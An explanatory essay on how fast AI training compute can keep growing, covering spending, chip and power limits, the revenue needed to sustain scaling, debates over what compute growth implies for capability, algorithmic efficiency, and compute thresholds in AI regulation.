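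| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Investment rises by four orders of magnitude from the top of the table to the bottom, and lead time rises by four or five years. Epoch AI therefore estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that stock was growing 2.2x a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

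Epoch AI's five-year delay is plausible if investors wait for results at every step, because the delays accumulate. If each step multiplies the stock by 2.2, going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes more than five steps, and each wait is about a third of a year longer than the one before. The extra waiting adds up to about four years, close to Epoch AI's result. If investors instead committed to ten times as much at once, they would need less than two steps, and the total delay would be less than two years.

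The extra lead time per tenfold increase is also uncertain. Epoch AI's main estimate is about a year, but one of its caveats compares 4 months with 8 months. In the stepwise calculation, the trillion-dollar stock would fall in 2032 with 4 months of extra lead time and in 2033 with 8 months.

Evidence since then suggests that developers can shorten some of these waits. xAI had already finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2025 finding that developers can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. Developers also don't always wait for one project to pay off before starting the next. In April 2026, OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate programme had 0.3 gigawatts running at Abilene and six more US sites under construction.

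Spending has also sped up. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because much of the capacity that opened in 2026 results from decisions made in 2024 and 2025, and the longest delays come at the chip-factory stage, which no single developer has reached.

The delay also applies to a developer's total compute, not directly to its largest training run. Epoch AI thought developers could keep training compute growing 5x a year for another one or two years by giving a larger share of their machines to training. The growth would then have lasted until late 2026 or 2027.

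### Growth after spending levels off

*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post by Vladimir Nesov, covers what happens once budgets stop rising. In his estimates, a leading training system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and would cost $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026, which is growth of 2.35x a year. At that pace, one system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030. He thinks developers probably couldn't pay that much unless AI had become far more capable and profitable by then.

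If spending levels off, compute grows only as fast as chips improve in price-performance, about 1.4x a year. The speed of leading systems had been growing 3.55x a year, which meant it doubled in under seven months. At the slower rate it would double about every two years, the pace of Moore's law. Nesov calculates that training systems would get about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, and that the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050.

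Readers of the post questioned the 1.4x. One worked from chip supply instead of budgets, expecting chip production to grow 1.3x a year and chip efficiency 1.2x. Together these give 1.56x, which shortens the 22 years to 17. The same reader suggested that chip makers would have to accept lower profits if customers stopped increasing their spending. Nesov replied that profit margins made up at most 60% of a system's cost. Removing them would make computation 2.5 times cheaper, but only once, and would save less than three years.

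The 1.4x could also be too high. Chip companies pay for research out of their sales, so if sales stop growing, chips may improve more slowly. None of these adjustments brings growth close to 3.55x, so the slowdown is a safer prediction than its date. The date depends on when investors stop increasing their spending, so Nesov's choice of 2028 or 2029 is a judgement about finance.

So far, spending has kept up with his projection. The New Carlisle site cost more than he expected a leading system to cost in 2026, although a data centre can serve many purposes and isn't necessarily a training system.

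### The leading developers' share of the world's chips

Some developers can expand faster than the chip industry for a while by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. Those two companies, xAI, and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta probably used less than half in total. The rest went to uses such as smaller developers' models and the systems that choose advertisements and posts on social media.

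These estimates are tentative. OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how much of the parent company's compute went to the most advanced models. The world total is also uncertain, because chips take months to install. If chips enter use three months after they are sold, about 16 million H100 equivalents were running at the end of 2025. If they take six months, the total was about 12 million.

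In Epoch AI's illustration, the top two developers start with 20% of the world's compute. Their compute grows 4x a year, as OpenAI's did, while the world's grows 3x. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five years.

The growth would have to end sooner if supply grew more slowly. If the world's total grew only 2.5x a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for recent chip sales, the top two developers would go from using 20% of the world's AI chips to using all of them in about three and a half years, by the middle of 2029. Their growth would have to slow well before then, since other companies need chips too.

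After that, the leading developers could keep increasing their compute 4x a year only if the whole industry's compute grew that fast too. If price-performance improves 1.38x a year, spending would have to rise 4 / 1.38 = 2.9x a year. Starting from the $1 trillion that Epoch AI suggests for 2027, the world would spend about $8 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2029 and $24 trillion in 2030. The 2030 figure is roughly a fifth of the world's current economic output.

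Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop at that point. If annual spending stayed flat, developers would still add chips every year, each new generation of chips would be better, and researchers could train new models on the compute they had.

### Spending, power and chips in 2026

The largest cloud companies made $156.1 billion in capital expenditures in the first quarter of 2026, close to the $155.1 billion projected from the trend. The 1 June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected $770 billion for the full year and more than $1 trillion for 2027. The companies' capital spending has been rising about 70% a year, and chips are getting 30% to 40% more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates let the companies buy 2.2x to 2.4x as much new computing power each year as the year before, close to the measured 2.5x.

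So the current level of investment doesn't support 5x growth in training compute indefinitely. Training for longer and giving each run a larger share of the existing machines can keep up that growth only for a while.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point, they have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. An August case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. But the build-out would then depend more on lenders and shareholders, who can change their minds quickly.

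US investment in AI is already near the share of GDP that Carey considered the maximum for one experiment. AI data centres, computing hardware and networking accounted for about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to the 12 June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A single training run that cost 1% of GDP would exceed all of that investment. Epoch AI's $1 trillion estimate for AI capital spending equals about 3% of US GDP, but it covers the whole world.

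Electricity has been less of a constraint than many people expected. Since the middle of 2024, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3x a year, while its computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3x a year. Computing capacity has grown faster because chips do about 1.4x as much work per unit of power each year. If developers could no longer find more power for a single site, they could still spread a training run over several sites, but the computing capacity of each site would grow only about 1.4x a year, the rate Nesov expects when budgets stop rising.

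According to Epoch AI, chip production in 2025 was limited by advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and by the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Factories making the processors had spare capacity. By May 2026, memory made up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. Demand was also growing faster than supply in the rental market, where the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% during the year. When prices rise, a developer's spending grows faster than its compute.

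Chip output can still rise quickly. TSMC, the company that makes most advanced AI chips, produced one to two million H100s in 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to two million H100s, double the previous quarter's total (Epoch AI). The number of TPUs rose by only about 65%, and faster chips accounted for the rest. This suggests that supply had not reached a fixed limit by late 2026, although one strong quarter for one supplier doesn't change the trend for the industry.

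### How much revenue would raise the ceiling

All these limits assume that AI doesn't earn enough to pay for its own expansion. In 2018, Carey thought the trend could last much longer than a decade only if economic output began to grow at least tenfold a year, presumably because of extremely powerful AI. With his formula corrected, output would have to grow sixfold to ninefold a year.

AI companies' revenue has recently grown faster than the cost of training runs. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. Its annualised spending on compute reached almost $40 billion in the third quarter, so revenue of this size can already pay for compute on a scale Carey thought only a government could afford.

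The table estimates the revenue a developer would need to stay on Nesov's path, with the cost of the largest system rising 2.35x a year. It assumes that the developer pays for the system over four years, spends 60% of its revenue on compute and has no other machines. Real developers have other machines, so they would need more revenue than the table shows. The last column compares the required revenue with current world output of about $110 trillion.

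| Year | Cost of the largest system | Annual revenue needed | Share of current world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $140 billion | $60 billion | 0.05% |
| 2030 | $770 billion | $320 billion | 0.3% |
| 2032 | $4.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion | 1.6% |
| 2034 | $23 trillion | $10 trillion | 9% |

The revenue needed for 2028 is only slightly more than Anthropic was earning in May 2026. Reaching the 2030 figure would take growth of about 1.7x a year from there, much slower than Anthropic's recent growth. Nesov's $770 billion system is less far-fetched than it looked in 2025, as long as developers can build it and revenue doesn't stall.

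The requirement becomes much harder to meet in the following years. By 2032 one developer would need revenue of $1.8 trillion, and by 2034 it would need revenue equal to almost a tenth of current world output. Fast revenue growth can't continue for long either. If Anthropic's revenue tripled every year from $45 billion, it would equal current world output in about seven years. A company's revenue can grow faster than the economy only while that revenue is a small share of the economy. After that, spending on compute could keep rising 2.35x a year only if AI made the economy grow at that rate.

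## Judging what compute growth says about AI progress

In 2018 OpenAI took the rapid growth of compute as a sign that far more capable systems might be only a few years off. Garfinkel replied that fast compute growth is at least as good a reason for pessimism. People already knew roughly what the systems of 2018 could do. If developers had used far more compute than anyone realised to reach that level, each unit of compute had produced less progress than people thought. The progress was also harder to sustain, since Carey had calculated that such growth would become unaffordable within about a decade.

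### The same progress from more compute

Suppose AI systems improved by 60 points in six years on some agreed scale, and compute caused all of it. Researchers first believe that compute doubled every 24 months, as under Moore's law, but then learn that it doubled every 3.4 months.

| Doubling time | Doublings in six years | Points per doubling | Future points per year at the same growth rate | Future points per year if compute slows to Moore's law |
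|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 3 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 3.4 months | 21.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 1.4 |

As long as compute keeps growing at its past rate, the correction makes no difference, and systems keep gaining 10 points a year. But once the money runs out and compute growth falls back to the rate of Moore's law, progress slows to 1.4 points a year.

Combining the new growth rate with the old gain per doubling produces forecasts that are too optimistic. At 3.5 doublings a year and 20 points per doubling, systems would have gained 70 points a year, or more than 400 over six years, but they gained only 60 in that time.

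The slowdown is milder if compute isn't the only cause of progress. If better algorithms had supplied 5 of the 10 points a year and kept doing so, progress would fall to 5.7 points a year. Garfinkel, like OpenAI, assumed that compute was one of the main causes of progress.

Conversely, someone who thought compute was still doubling every 3.4 months after 2018 would have underestimated the gain from each doubling. With a doubling time of 5.8 months, six years contain only 12.4 doublings, so the same 60 points would be 4.8 points per doubling.

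Garfinkel treated the pessimistic reading as the default because people read similar trends that way in other fields. For example, drug companies have spent exponentially more on research while the pace of new drug discovery has stayed flat, a pattern called Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). He accepted that AI might be different but wanted clear reasons for thinking so.

He also expected progress to slow "pretty soon", barring major changes, but it hasn't. Growth in the largest training runs did slow around 2018, but spending has kept rising, and several measures of AI capability have improved faster since 2024. This doesn't refute his reasoning about returns, because spending hasn't reached the limit that was supposed to cause the slowdown.

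### Thresholds based on the brain

Garfinkel described one way to defend the optimistic reading. If a fixed amount of compute is enough to train a system that can do much of what people do, faster compute growth brings that system nearer, even if each earlier doubling achieved little. To make this argument convincing, someone would have to estimate that threshold independently, show that compute will reach it before growth ends, and show that reaching it is nearly sufficient to produce such a system. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could do all three.

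Carey proposed three such thresholds. The first is the compute needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years, roughly a childhood. The second is the compute needed to simulate a brain for 285 years, which allows for AI systems learning more slowly than people. AlphaGo Zero played about 2.5 million games before it surpassed the best humans, and a person would need 285 years to play that many at an hour per game. The third is the compute needed to simulate the evolution of nervous systems, with 10^25 neurons running for a billion years.

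The table converts these thresholds to FLOP. The ranges for the 285-year threshold apply Carey's brain estimates to the longer period.

| Threshold | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain for 18 years | 1.7 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^33 |
| Brain for 285 years | 2.7 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^34 |
| Evolution | 3 × 10^41 | not given | 3 × 10^51 |

The brain estimates vary so much because researchers disagree about how much of the brain's detail matters. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared computer vision programs with the retina and scaled up to the whole brain, which gave 3 × 10^13 FLOP per second. Simulating the electrical behaviour of each neuron takes about 10^18, and simulating the brain's chemistry about 10^25. At 4x a year, compute would take 19 years to grow from the lowest childhood estimate to the highest. Even at OpenAI's 2018 rate, it would take 11 years. Uncertainty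 about the threshold therefore matters more than uncertainty about the growth rate.

*On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, argues for the lower estimates of the brain's computation because forecasters want to know how much useful computation a brain does, and simulating its physical details may require far more. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 FLOP per second puts the childhood threshold at about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The post predicted a training run of about that size within five years, and GPT-4 passed the threshold after four.

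Reaching a compute threshold hasn't been enough to match human abilities, though. In 2020, GPT-3 exceeded the low estimates for both 18 and 285 years, but it fell far short of an adult's range of abilities. Grok 4 used nearly as much compute as Carey's middle estimate for a childhood, yet GPT-5, released a month later, scored better on benchmarks and probably used less training compute. Carey's comparison assumes that the AI learns as efficiently as a person, from similar data and with similar built-in knowledge. Without those conditions, having the compute of a brain is weak evidence of what a system can do. The forum post likewise predicted that developers would have enough compute before they had the right algorithms.

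One reader of the post raised this objection by comparing AlphaZero with a blackbird, whose brain has roughly the same computing power by the post's estimate. The reader thought the blackbird much more impressive because it copes with the real world and can't practise by dying millions of times.

Carey also suggested a comparison that doesn't require estimating the brain's compute. If the step from AlphaGo Zero to human-level AI looks larger than the step from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, it should take more than another 300,000-fold increase in compute. A 300,000-fold increase over OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero is about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 100 times what Grok 4 used. If training compute grows 4x a year from Grok 4, a training run would reach that size in late 2028. But the comparison depends on judging which step is larger, and people disagree about that as much as they do about the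 brain's compute.

### Measuring progress before revising it

*On AI and Compute* also questions whether Garfinkel was justified in holding progress fixed. It treats capability as the product of compute and algorithms. If compute is higher than people thought and capability is known exactly, the estimate of algorithms' contribution has to fall. But in 2018 nobody had measured capability exactly, so people could instead have concluded that AI was more capable than it looked.

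In the comments, a reader asked whether the post's author would agree with Garfinkel if a good measure of capability existed. The author said yes, if people had known both the level and the rate of progress on it before OpenAI published its trend. The reader thought that researchers' impressions of progress were already a weak measure of this kind. On that view, forecasters who had relied on such impressions without knowing about the growth in compute should have moved their predicted dates for human-level AI later.

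Researchers have since built better measures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. The method assumes nothing about how ability grows with time or compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a scale of this kind, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The objection therefore largely no longer applies to recent years. But a point on the index has no fixed practical value, so ten points near the top may be more or less useful to a user than ten points lower down.

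Garfinkel added that OpenAI's trend covered only the best-funded projects, so it is much less informative if progress depends more on the compute that talented researchers typically have than on what the team with the most compute can do. This distinction has mattered less since about 2018, when compute for frontier models stopped growing much faster than compute for notable models as a whole.

### Diminishing returns

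Lohn used OpenAI's data on GPT-4 to show how little each increase in compute can improve accuracy. OpenAI had tested models of different sizes on 23 programming problems and found that their performance followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute reduces the error measure by the same proportion. That measure, the average logarithm of the pass rate, is hard to interpret, so Lohn converted it to a plain pass rate. Lohn also converted compute to dollars by assuming that GPT-4 cost $100 million.

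The last column of the table is a calculation of how often a model would get ten such programs right in a row if each attempt were independent.

| Training cost | Pass rate | Ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% | 1% |
| $100 million | 74% | 5% |
| $1 billion | about 80% | 11% |
| $1 trillion | 91% | 39% |

Spending 100,000 times as much raises the pass rate for one program by less than half, but makes ten correct programs in a row more than 30 times as likely. A small gain in accuracy can therefore matter a great deal when one mistake ruins a task with many steps. In Lohn's example of multiplication, a model that gets most digits right still gets the answer wrong, so its ability to multiply seems to appear suddenly once it rarely misses a digit. He thinks something similar could happen with tasks such as writing original malware, and recommends breaking complex tasks into simpler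 parts whose success rates researchers can predict.

Accuracy can level off while the length of the tasks a model can complete keeps growing exponentially. If a model makes independent errors and can't correct them, halving a small error rate doubles the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success. That number is 69 at 99% accuracy per step and 138 at 99.5%.

Because the curve is so flat, it is a poor guide to the cost of reaching a given accuracy. Lohn calculates that reaching 94.4% through scale alone would cost more than a quadrillion dollars. A power law drawn through his figures for $10 million and $100 million gives about $1.6 trillion, over 600 times less. Both amounts are unaffordable, but the gap shows how much a small difference in the fitted curve can change the estimate. Developers had already reached 94.4% by November 2023 by finding better ways to use GPT-4.

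### Algorithms and data

Training compute is a less reliable guide to AI progress when developers also learn to do more with the same amount. Researchers measure this efficiency gain as the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year. Multiplying that factor by the annual growth factor of training compute gives the annual growth factor of effective compute.

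Estimates of the gain vary widely. The last column of the table shows how much of the growth in effective compute comes from training compute, assuming training compute grows 5x a year and using logarithms as before.

| Source | Efficiency gain per year | What it covers | Share from training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.2x | tested algorithms, at about 10^23 FLOP | 67% |
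| Ho, 2024 | about 3x | pre-training, 2012–2023 | 59% |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | about 4x | a guess by Anthropic's chief executive | 54% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10x (2x to 50x) | a best guess for all training | 41% (70% to 29%) |
| MIRI | 16x to 60x | catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 37% to 28% |

Ho concluded in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that better algorithms had contributed less than larger scale over the previous decade. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) presents his result alongside two similar estimates, Amodei's and one of about 3x a year based on open models. The best guess of 10x also comes from Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), where he found published estimates with error bars from 1.1x to 300x.

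The highest figures in the table come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). They describe the rate of decline in the compute needed to match a result that another model has already achieved. Catching up can be much easier than advancing the frontier because a developer can learn from the earlier model's outputs. For example, the small language model DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute.

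Ho gives several other reasons to distrust the numbers. Few models have both a known training compute and a long record on the same benchmarks, so one or two points can drastically change a fitted line. His own 2024 study assumed that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time, and a critic calculated that this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. Most studies also leave out much of post-training. Many gains that researchers attributed to algorithms may come from better training data.

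In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time. They could account for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, whereas Ho's study had implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They also found that some innovations help much more at larger scale. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

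If this pattern holds, efficiency growth depends partly on compute growth. Developers got much of the transformer's efficiency gain only as they scaled it up, so slower compute growth would also slow efficiency gains. Compute would then play a larger role than the shares in the table imply. But the evidence comes from small experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate by about five orders of magnitude to reach 10^23 FLOP.

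### Reinforcement learning and compute spent on answers

OpenAI's recent models show that training compute and capability can be only loosely connected. GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times as much compute as GPT-4 and scored 11 points higher on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5 but scored another 12 points higher, largely because of reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 allow a cleaner comparison, because the Chinese developer made R1, a reasoning model, by training V3 further. V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7. Models without reasoning training have improved by about 6 points a year, so the extra training added about a year's worth of that progress and used far less compute than training V3 did.

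Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it do more computation before it answers, which is not counted in its training compute. OpenAI's "Pro" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 do this, and they scored between 0.3 and 3.0 points above the standard versions. The frontier has been rising 14 points a year, so a 3-point gain equals two to three months of progress.

Philosopher Toby Ord argues that scaling up reinforcement learning mainly makes models more expensive to run, because they reason for longer. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, and that there is little data on reinforcement learning. If Ord is right, Garfinkel's point about sustainability applies here too, since users would have to keep paying more per answer to get the same rate of progress.

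### Have capabilities accelerated?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested whether progress had sped up on four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time
- an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks
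- an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a fixed date. One option used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models. To compare the curves, Epoch AI fitted each to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. This method penalises curves that fit past data well but forecast badly.

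Progress had accelerated on every measure except WeirdML. The two separate lines gave the best forecasts overall. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the study is much better evidence of a speed-up than of its exact size or shape.

The exception matters because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained for much. The other measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. Progress may have sped up less in other areas. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year of models from before reasoning training, so the test could easily have missed a change.

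Training compute can't explain the acceleration by itself. It has grown about 5x a year since 2020, and no study has found that the rate rose in 2024. Either each unit of training compute now yields more improvement, or other inputs have grown faster. Growth in reinforcement learning fits the timing, as does growth in the computation that reasoning models use when they answer. Some of this growth must be temporary, since reinforcement learning's share of training compute can't keep rising.

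In November 2026, METR reported a further acceleration at Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considered that share very uncertain.

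Outsiders can't check most of this, because before publication Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR found most useful. METR also warned that its measure favours tasks that are easy to verify. Part of the acceleration may be Anthropic catching up with its competitors. Its best released model was about 3 points behind the leader on Epoch AI's index in early October 2025, but ahead by June 2026.

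### What forecasters can still infer

To forecast AI progress over the next year or two, it is usually better to extrapolate a measure of capability directly than to extrapolate training compute and guess its effect on capability. No known training run has exceeded Grok 4's compute since July 2025, yet the best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 147.5 to 162.5 between then and June 2026. A forecast based on the published compute record would have predicted no progress over that period.

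Compute trends can help estimate how much AI progress would slow if compute growth slowed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that growth of 5x a year until 2030 would allow training runs about 3,000 times larger than today's. Nesov expects growth to fall to 1.4x a year once spending levels off. If capability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, progress would then continue at 53% of its previous pace if algorithmic efficiency kept improving 3x a year, or 67% if it improved 10x a year. Both figures are probably too high, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms and some algorithms only help at larger scale.

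Garfinkel's main inference still holds, though in a weaker form than in 2018. Progress that depends on fast compute growth will slow when that growth ends, but the slowdown will be smaller if other inputs keep improving. To conclude from faster compute growth that a particular capability is nearer, we need separate evidence about how much compute that capability requires.

### What this means for compute-based rules

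Tests measure a model's capability better than training compute does, but they can be run only once the model exists. A developer can calculate compute before training starts, so a legal threshold based on it is a reasonable way to decide which projects a regulator should look at early.

A training compute threshold can miss capable models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from August 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, which is roughly a thirtieth of the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It scored 136.8 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 126.2 for the original GPT-4, which used about twice the threshold. The intervals around the two scores overlap slightly, but gpt-oss-20b was probably more capable, and a threshold meant to cover models with GPT-4's abilities would have missed it.

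Updating the threshold doesn't fully solve the problem, because whether it should rise or fall depends on the purpose of the rule. If legislators want to cover only the largest training runs, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP has to rise with the compute those runs use, to about 10^27 after three years of 5x annual growth. If they want to cover every model above a fixed level of capability, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. After three years, it would be about 4 × 10^23 FLOP if efficiency improved 3x a year, or 10^22 if it improved 10x a year, which is low enough to include many small models.

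No single compute threshold can do both jobs. A regulator concerned about a specific danger, such as help with cyberattacks, also needs to test models directly, including with the extra computation users can buy for generating answers.
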